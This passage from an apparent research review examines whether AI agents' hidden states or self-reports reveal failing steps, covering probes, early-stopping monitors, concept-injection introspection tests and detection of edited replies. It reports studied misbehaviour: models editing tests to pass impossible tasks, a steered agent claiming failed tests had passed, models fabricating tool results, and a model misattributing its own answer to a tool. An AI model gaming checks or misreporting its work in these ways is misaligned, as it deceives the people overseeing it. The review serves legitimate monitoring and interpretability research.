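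Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error in the case described earlier, reporting its own correct answer, 491, as the tool's result. When Anthropic then had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", so it could evidently question the report after making it. A detector that only checked which source was right would have missed this error, because the number was correct.

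### Agents that write out their reasoning

Behavioural evidence suggests that reasoning agents often miss failures too, even though writing that the toggle is still off, which a decision model can't do, might help them avoid the problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected one fault into each of many multi-step tasks and had a judge model decide whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem. The six agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the environments produce errors of their own.

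Three of the six were reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models, changed their plans 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Prompting agents to check every result made no difference. Some of the missed faults may have been undetectable, since a price that is 20% too high need not contradict anything the agent has seen.

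In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value, and the failure was visible in the result itself. When the result carried an error status, the model never invented a value or a false reason for withholding one. When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", it did one or the other 45.3% of the time. Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate of these fabrications from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model could therefore recognise most of these failures when it had to comment on them. This is similar to how well the second question worked in ALFWorld.

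None of this involves hidden states. In *Breaking Bad*, the closest work on the internals of full reasoning agents, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. They had each model write stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, was going well or badly, without saying so outright. They then subtracted the average hidden state over the good stories from the average over the bad ones, and called the resulting direction task badness. To check it, they showed the models a message that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. The hidden states moved along the direction as N increased, up to about ten failures, but increasing M had no comparable effect.

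They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In runs where it cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's length over the ten turns before the model first edited the tests. By the end of those runs, task badness had dropped to 0.8%, about the level on solvable tasks, although the real task remained unsolved. Like the "desperate" vector in the previous section, the direction seems to follow failures the agent can see.

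The steering results are the most direct evidence on whether agents register failure. Subtracting the direction at a quarter of the hidden state's length lowered cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and the agent still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. Subtracting it at half the length stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after the tool's output showed that it had failed. This suggests that the model needs something in or near this direction to interpret a failure message. However, the intervention was about twenty times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, and it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.8 points, so some of the effect may be general damage to the model.

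In GPT-OSS-20B, activation along the direction was high in failing runs whether or not the agent went on to cheat. The direction is therefore a poor predictor of cheating, but this result is what we would expect if it represents failure.

The models may have more than one such signal. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction for Qwen3-8B from games in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each guess. On competition mathematics, the hidden states moved towards the low end of this direction just before the model abandoned an approach, and steering towards that end made it backtrack more. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a similar axis for comparison and found it nearly perpendicular to task badness. The two groups constructed their directions quite differently, so this could be due to the methods as much as the models.

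Other studies probe agents at different points. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes the last token of a tool call to predict whether the call is wrong, before any result comes back. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use hidden states to detect whole runs that have failed, which the next section covers.

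In *Breaking Bad*, the test results reported every failure, and *The Value Axis* involved no tool actions. No one seems to have given a full reasoning agent matched versions of the same step, including one that fails silently but is recorded as a success, and probed its hidden states before it writes anything about the result. The timing would matter because once the agent has written "the toggle is still off", a probe could detect the failure from that sentence.

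## Can hidden states show early that an agent's run will fail?

A coding agent may work for fifty steps before anyone can test the result. If its hidden states showed after a few steps that the run would fail, a developer could stop it, start again or ask a person for help. An early warning has to predict an outcome that depends partly on steps the agent hasn't taken yet, whereas the gate in the previous section only has to judge whether the last step worked.

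### Predicting success from a whole run

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studies agents that run shell commands (Bash), query a database (SQL) or write Python functions, with at most ten turns per task. The agents use three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters.

One method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how much the hidden state changes during a run. It takes the state at successive points, such as the end of the agent's reasoning and the end of its action, and computes

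change of direction = 1 − cos(h_t, h_{t+1})

relative distance = |h_{t+1} − h_t| / |h_t|

It also divides the straight-line distance between the first and last states by the total distance travelled. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for a run that ends near where it began. A logistic regression predicts success from 28 such numbers.

The other method, the Action Representation Probe, uses the content of the states. It averages the final-layer states at the end of each action, reduces the average to the 64 directions along which runs vary most, and fits a logistic regression to the result. It leaves out the final "submit" command because that could give the probe an easy cue.

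Mammen and colleagues compared both with the average token probability and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses 48 features of how token probabilities develop over the run. These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

| Model and task | Average token probability | 48 probability features | Change in hidden states | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
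| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

In each of the nine combinations of model and task, one of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC, by 0.03 to 0.14. The action probe was the best method in eight of the nine. The change in hidden states beat the 48 probability features in only five, so how far the states move seems to predict failure about as well as the output does.

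Both methods summarise the complete run, so these figures show how well they grade finished runs. Mammen and colleagues suggest applying the probe before each action takes effect, but they did not test it on partial runs. Each model also attempted each task only once, so a probe could score well just by detecting hard tasks. The two baselines don't rule this out, because neither uses the text of the task.

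### Stopping runs in the first rounds

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested early prediction of failure in three small models. Each model did 800 runs of TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and 800 of WebShop, a shopping task. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would eventually fail.

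On TextCraft, the probes' AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was close to guessing at first and became informative only after the second round. The AUROC of the Qwen3-1.7B probe rose from 0.591 after one round to 0.896 after three. A classifier that used token probabilities, lengths and the number of error messages barely beat guessing in the first round. It became useful around round three or four, when more than a third of the runs had already ended.

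Any rule that stops runs early will sometimes stop one that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues therefore let the user set a target for recall, here the share of successful runs that the rule allows to finish. They place a gate after each of the six rounds and choose the thresholds as follows:

1. Give each gate a budget, such as letting at least 95% of successful runs pass.
2. Find the lowest threshold that meets this budget with 95% confidence, judging by successful runs in a calibration set. If all n of them pass, the lower confidence bound is 0.05^(1/n), so a 95% budget needs at least 59 successes. With fewer, the gate stops nothing.
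3. Try six possible budgets at each of the six gates, which makes 46,656 combinations. On separate tasks, keep the combinations whose overall recall exceeds the target by at least two points, and use the one that saves the most tokens.

The search is necessary because the cascade's recall depends on both the recall of each gate and how much the gates overlap in the successful runs they stop. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

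| Share of generated tokens saved | Best single gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

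Average recall on new tasks stayed within 2.4 points of the target. The cascade also failed safely in ALFWorld. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts there, too few to calibrate the gates, and the cascade saved just 1% to 4%.

Most of these savings came from the hidden states. Using only the visible features reduced the saving for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop from about 42% to 10% at a 95% target. But the visible features, like the baselines of Mammen and colleagues, did not include the task text, so the probe's advantage could again come from detecting which tasks are hard.

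### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. In their example, an agent solved one task from the web framework Django nine times in ten and another one time in ten. A predictor that used no information from the runs scored 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each task.

In the same example, a probe that detects only task difficulty can save much of the computation at high recall without identifying which runs are failing. Suppose the stopping rule immediately abandons every attempt at the harder task. It stops 10 of the 20 runs and loses one of the 10 successes, so its recall is 90% and it saves about half the computation. But the agent then never solves the harder task.

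In 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on coding tasks, a predictor based on each task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 without observing the run. Published AUROCs for monitors that observe the run are often between 0.85 and 0.94. In a second collection, with 17 models and ten subject areas, a predictor using only the benchmark's difficulty label and the subject area reached 0.826, while predictors that read the run reached 0.73 to 0.75.

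Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then compared only successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task:

| Early predictor | When it reads the run | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probes, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | After 1 to 10 turns | 0.509 on average |
| Hidden-state probes, Laguna-XS.2 | After 1 to 10 turns | 0.513 on average |
| Automata, a published monitor they rebuilt | After 1 turn | 0.507 |
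| EarlyEval, a released monitor | After 1 step | 0.49–0.52 |
| Visible features of the Llama runs | After 5 turns | 0.543 |

The hidden-state test replayed runs that Silva, Tu and Monperrus collected for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. It used linear probes trained at four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Only one of these configurations was significantly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The hidden states almost perfectly encoded the code repository and the length of the run, both of which can indicate difficulty. For Laguna, three simple measures of length gave a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but within a task their AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing, as expected.

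This is good evidence against a strong early signal in these two models, though not against a weak one. The Laguna test could detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 but could easily miss one of 0.53. It also excluded every run longer than 16,000 tokens, and the median run in the collection is about 36,000 tokens long, so it provides little evidence about long runs.

The training method may matter too. The probes were trained on all tasks together, which makes task difficulty the easiest thing to learn. Gekhman and colleagues instead trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same question. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried the equivalent for visible features and got at most 0.547 after five turns, but they do not report results for hidden states.

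### Which positive results survive

Two patterns in the critique suggest that a real signal is more likely later in a run and in weaker agents. Among the same 63,657 Llama runs, the within-task AUROC of the visible features rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Across the 17 models, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, for instance by getting stuck in a loop.

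Both patterns are compatible with the results in *Doomed from the Start*, whose agents have at most 7 billion parameters. The WebShop probe that improved from 0.591 to 0.896 is the most promising case. The shopping request stays the same from round to round, so a probe that recognised only hard requests should not improve this much. Still, the first search results may show that no product fits, which would make every attempt at that request likely to fail. The high scores after one round of TextCraft are more doubtful, because by then the model has done little except read the task. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data could show whether the probes detect more than a task's difficulty, but the AUROCs they report pool all tasks.

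Checking the results of Mammen and colleagues would require new runs, with several attempts per task. A preregistered test by Bulut gives some reason to doubt the method based on changes in hidden states. On mathematical reasoning, summaries of a run's internal dynamics added no detectable AUROC to a baseline that included each problem's difficulty, even with the window extended to 2,048 tokens.

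Silva and colleagues instead used their runs to test whether hidden states show that the code passes its tests at a given moment. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. The probes also predicted the state of the code about 25 steps later better than chance. The researchers call this a latent programming horizon.

These figures also pool different tasks. Every task starts with code that fails the tests, so a probe that recognised only whether the agent had edited anything yet would do better than chance. The probe may also be predicting less far ahead than it appears to, because the median run has 52 steps but only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later. Predictions for 50 steps ahead stayed slightly above chance, at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other, which would be expected if part of the signal is task difficulty.

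*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) addresses the critique better than most studies. Its data contain 11 runs for each of 500 coding tasks, and its monitor learns partly from successful and failed runs of the same task. The monitor raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. At a 5% false alarm rate, it cut token use by 15% to 20%. The researchers also applied one monitor to runs by several other models, so the approach does not require access to the acting model's hidden states.

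Probes may do better when they judge an action the agent has just written. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* tested single tool calls by 18 models on 750 requests. For most of the models it analysed, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers, and many stayed above 0.75 on types of error absent from their training. The hidden state at the end of a call can reflect the actual mistake, much as the state at the answer token did for trivia. But each model handled each request only once, so the difficulty of the requests could have contributed to the scores here too. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, conclude that developers should not assume probes for tool errors remain reliable outside the conditions they were trained on.

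### How accurate a warning has to be

A weak signal could still be useful if little is lost by stopping a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks the agent solved. One policy relied only on how hard each task was, judged by another model's success rates, to choose the tasks with the most expected successes per token. With 2 million tokens in the Qwen runs, the agent solved 162 of the 500 tasks under this policy, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in rotation.

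In a comparison using the Laguna runs on 250 tasks, agents with a monitor that could stop runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than with this policy, and no more than with rotation. Combining the two reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

They then simulated monitors of known accuracy. Early stopping added to the benefit of choosing tasks well only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In another collection, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget was well above 10 million tokens, probably because a small budget goes mainly to tasks the agent usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

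These thresholds assume that the developer can switch to other tasks. Someone who needs one particular bug fixed can't, and might benefit from a monitor less accurate than the thresholds require, since any tokens it saves can only go to another attempt at the same bug.

A system can also interrupt a run and try to correct it. According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), this rescues some failing runs but derails others that would have succeeded. Even with perfect prediction, the gain was at most 4 to 8 percentage points, so how well the agent recovers after a warning can matter more than how accurate the warning is.

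### Errors that leave confidence unchanged

Some failures are obvious from an agent's actions but don't lower its confidence. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to find young cats in Seattle. The location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent typed "Seattle, WA" after it instead of replacing it, and submitted the combined text. It then tried to fix the field by typing again, with the same result, until the environment ended the run at step 16.

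Each typing action made sense by itself, and the model remained confident in it. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the predictor based on token probabilities that Mammen and colleagues used as a baseline, never raised an alarm. A predictor that tracked visible behaviour, such as how often the agent repeated an action, raised one at step 6.

Over 1,576 runs by four models, token probabilities predicted failure better than visible behaviour in the first 40% of a run, with an average AUROC of 0.720 against 0.680. In the last fifth, visible behaviour was the better predictor, at 0.760 against 0.714, which makes sense because repetition takes time to build up.

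The study did not examine hidden states, so the Seattle case doesn't show that the model's hidden states lacked a sign of the error. The "task badness" direction in the previous section responded to repeated failures, but there the model received a message after each failure. On the web page, it would have had to detect that the field still contained the wrong city. Even if a probe could find such a signal, it would have to predict failure better than counting repeated actions, which takes less compute and works with any model.

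Pan and colleagues also question how researchers label the training data. Most early-warning probes, including those in *Doomed from the Start*, are trained on data that labels every state in a failed run as failing, even if the agent has not yet made a mistake. Pan and colleagues instead had a language model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. The model's choice was within one step of a human's in 80% of 150 runs. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, their predictors would have stopped about 90% of successful runs when trained with the usual labels, and about 28% with the new ones. Part of this drop occurs because the new method labels fewer steps as failing, which lowers the predicted risk everywhere. A better-chosen threshold would therefore have closed some of the gap.

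Better labels may not be enough for hidden-state probes to work well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could find the step where a written chain of reasoning goes wrong. None of the individual probes did so better than a rule based only on the length of the text.

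## Can models report their own internal signals?

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states and labelled examples to train on. It would be simpler if the model could report that something was wrong. Models make statements about their inner workings, but they learned from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce such statements whether or not the statements match their internal states. They can also draw conclusions from what they have already written, as any outside reader could. A test of self-report has to rule out both explanations.

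### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by steering the hidden states and leaving the text unchanged, a method known as concept injection. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the hidden state just before it replies. Subtract the average state for other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
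2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge the reply. It counts as a success only if it reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then names the word or something close to it.

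Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, Opus 4.1 reported no injected thoughts. Opus 4 did about as well, and older Claude models mostly did worse. The tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The prompt is the same whether or not a vector is injected, so the model cannot tell from the prompt. It also cannot infer the answer from its own reply, because it claims detection before it names the word. Naming the word is weaker evidence of detection, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to output "bread" anyway. Saying "yes" requires more than this direct effect, unless the vectors make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors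 while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

### Disowning a word

In a second test, the text does contain something odd. Lindsey asks the model to read a sentence and give the word that comes to mind, but prefills its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

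Opus 4.1 could disown the prefilled word "bread" just by rereading the text, because the word has nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the trials with the "bread" vector added to the hidden states before the word. The text was unchanged, but the model disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the vector after the word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model partly checks the word against what it had been about to say, which is still present in the earlier hidden states.

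The test separates the visible text from the hidden states behind it. But the injected vector may not act as a plan to say "bread"; it might instead change how the model represents the sentence, so that "bread" seems a sensible response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that it kept the words but not that it represented their meaning as before. When the injection works, the model's report is false, since it never chose the word.

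Other prefill tests make it much easier for the model to answer by rereading the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which found surprise directions in Llama 3.1 70B, told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to finish the reply, look through it for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and judge whether researchers had written its start, so it could have answered correctly from the text alone.

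### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The rates below count only coherent replies:

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
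| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrong, they named common, concrete, pleasant things, whatever the concept was. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

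The timing of Qwen's guesses supports this. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Continued injection seems to produce many of the correct answers by pushing the model towards the word, without the model needing to recognise the injected concept.

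Even the detection is partly an artefact of a bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it also answered "yes" in 29% of coherent replies when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the real question than to any of these, so some sensitivity remains, but a simple control question about breathing underwater would have missed much of the bias.

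In a smaller model, the bias toward YES fully explains the apparent detection of injected thoughts. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an injection raised the score for YES relative to NO in Llama 3.1 8B. A strong injection at the first layer raised this margin by 3.19 when the model was asked about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was asked factual questions whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. Correcting for the model's usual preference for NO would have given a detection accuracy of 97.3% for that strong injection, with none of it due to introspection.

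Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model could not answer just by being pushed towards "yes". When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in the first few layers, and its accuracy fell to chance for injections in later layers. Their explanation is that attention picks out the disturbed sentence almost immediately, but the model then needs many layers to turn this into an answer.

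This is good evidence that a small model can use information about a disturbance. However, adding a vector in the first layers is much like changing the input, since the hidden states there hold little more than the tokens. The model might find the altered sentence the same way it would find a sentence containing a strange word.

### The role of post-training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the report. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of its 62 layers.

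The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. At the same injection strength, the instruction-tuned version claimed detection in just under 40% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Instruction tuning thus seems to have removed the false claims while barely changing how often the model claimed detection after an injection.

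The circuit that Macar and colleagues describe fits this pattern. In the tuned model, a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. Injected vectors activate many features just after the injection layer, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When Macar and colleagues restored the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into trials with no injection made the model report an injected thought up to 25% of the time.

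A vector that happened to point towards "yes" could not produce all of these results. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, the difference between their vectors triggered detection in both directions 23% of the time. A vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection if a single direction were responsible.

To find which part of training mattered, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage, and also trained further versions of their own. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to teach it to favour the better one in each pair.

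| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (released version) | −11.5 points |
| Further fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model's sensitivity to injections therefore depends on the contrast between better and worse answers. No single subject area in the preference data was necessary, and nobody has explained why such training would make a model sensitive to injections. Since the model answers "no" by default, preference training may simply teach it to deny unusual claims about itself, and a large disturbance may then interfere with the denial. Qwen's occasional reports of having hands would also fit this explanation.

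Macar and colleagues also found that models can report more than they usually do. Deleting the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% for a weaker injection, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. But they trained this vector on 8,000 examples of the same task, so part of the gain may be a learned habit of answering assertively.

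### A signal that fades before the answer

If training teaches models to answer "no", their hidden states may contain a signal that their replies never show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found such a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked about it in the next turn. The model could detect the concept only through the injection's effect on the stored states of earlier tokens.

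By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%. But when they read each layer as if it were the last, the probability approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then collapsed in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. On trials where the model answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

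Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. These figures are average probabilities for the next word, so they do not mean that the model correctly described the injection in 40% of its replies.

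The explanation may not have caused the improvement. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt gave meaningless filler text and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The model could answer that question just by detecting a prominent topic, without representing that anyone had put it there. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

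The injection barely changed answers to plain factual questions, but it changed answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. It therefore has some effect on questions the model is unsure about. In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With its best prompt, it was nearly always right about "programming" and never about "cats" or "bread". The vector's effects persist in the stored states, so a model could match them to a list without first recognising that anything was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that detection is blind to content.

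The average probabilities do not show whether the fading signal is miscalibrated or concealed, as the earlier diagnostic test defines those terms. Computing the AUROC of the final YES–NO margin for injected versus clean trials would distinguish the two.

### Introspection or a sense of oddness

The main sceptical objection is about what models detect when they detect an injection. In Lindsey's design, every altered hidden state is also an unusual one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third condition in which they left the hidden states unaltered. Instead, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

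When given only two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from ordinary trials, as Claude had, but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections too. Singh and colleagues then gave the models a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also passed the first test and failed the second.

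This suggests that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. The objection is less damaging than it may sound, because Lindsey also proposes anomaly detection as a possible mechanism and does not claim to have shown that the model represents its own states as such. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, since only Anthropic can perform injections on it, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. They also argue that telling the two manipulations apart would not be enough to establish introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became too large would detect many injections without introspection.

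The difference between monitoring one's own states and reacting to odd ones is central to a theory of self-knowledge. It matters less to someone who wants a warning, since either could provide one. But a detector of general oddness may flag harmless text and cannot show the user what is wrong.

### Noticing edited replies

Edited text is closer to what deployed models encounter. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether models can tell their own earlier words from words someone else put in their place.

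The researchers started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games, and kept those for which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted text (a prefill) arguing for the other option, either in the model's written reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked whether any of the text attributed to it was a prefill, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

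Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and none of the untampered replies. It also often returned to its usual preference, but not always in the same cases:

| Where the inserted text was | Flagged it but followed it | Abandoned it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

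When its reasoning was edited, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. In about half of those cases, it then described the inserted text as its own. A model can therefore return to its preference without reporting the edit, and returning and reporting seem to depend on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended much more on whether the text opposed the model's preference. A model with a stable preference may return to it without detecting the edit.

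Detection can rise above 35%. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of edits to its reasoning. Warning models about prefills beforehand also raised detection but led to more false alarms.

Models rarely mention such edits unless asked. When asked about ordinary conversations in which one reply had been replaced, Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced replies with an AUROC of 0.80. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked that an earlier reply was not theirs, and they rarely did so.

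When a model correctly denies writing an agent transcript, that can be weak evidence that it recognizes its own work. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of transcripts in which an agent had behaved badly, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny its own. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the coding runs, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

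### An injected vector is not a changed environment

In an injection experiment, researchers alter the model's hidden states without changing the text. When an agent's environment changes, the text of the observation changes, and the hidden states follow from it in the normal way. If a Wi-Fi toggle is still off after a tap, a model that could detect every injection perfectly should therefore report no injection.

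How well a model detects injections is therefore no evidence of whether it will notice a failed action. An agent can notice the failure by comparing the observation in its input with what the action should have achieved, which requires no access to its own internal states. Asking a decision model separately whether its last step worked, as in an earlier section, tests its ability to make this comparison.

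The experiments also make detection easier than it would be in use. Lindsey tells the model in the main prompt that injections are possible, whereas an agent gets no notice that a button is about to fail. The reported rates also come from the injection strengths and layers that work best. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

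Self-report could still provide useful information when the hidden states contain a comparison that the model's answer does not express. On the phone tasks, for example, probes separated real successes from falsely recorded ones better than the models' own scores did. A fair test would ask the model about such naturally occurring signals and check whether its reports contain information that a classifier could not learn from the text.

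The closest existing experiment does not pass that check. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's hidden states favoured a remembered fact or a false one in the prompt. They sorted the results into three levels, then gave the model 30 examples and asked it to predict the level for new cases. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear classifier only on the initial token vectors of two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50% to 57% of the time. It may have had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that predicting these levels does not require access to the model's internal conflict.

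## Could these signals make agents notice changed conditions?

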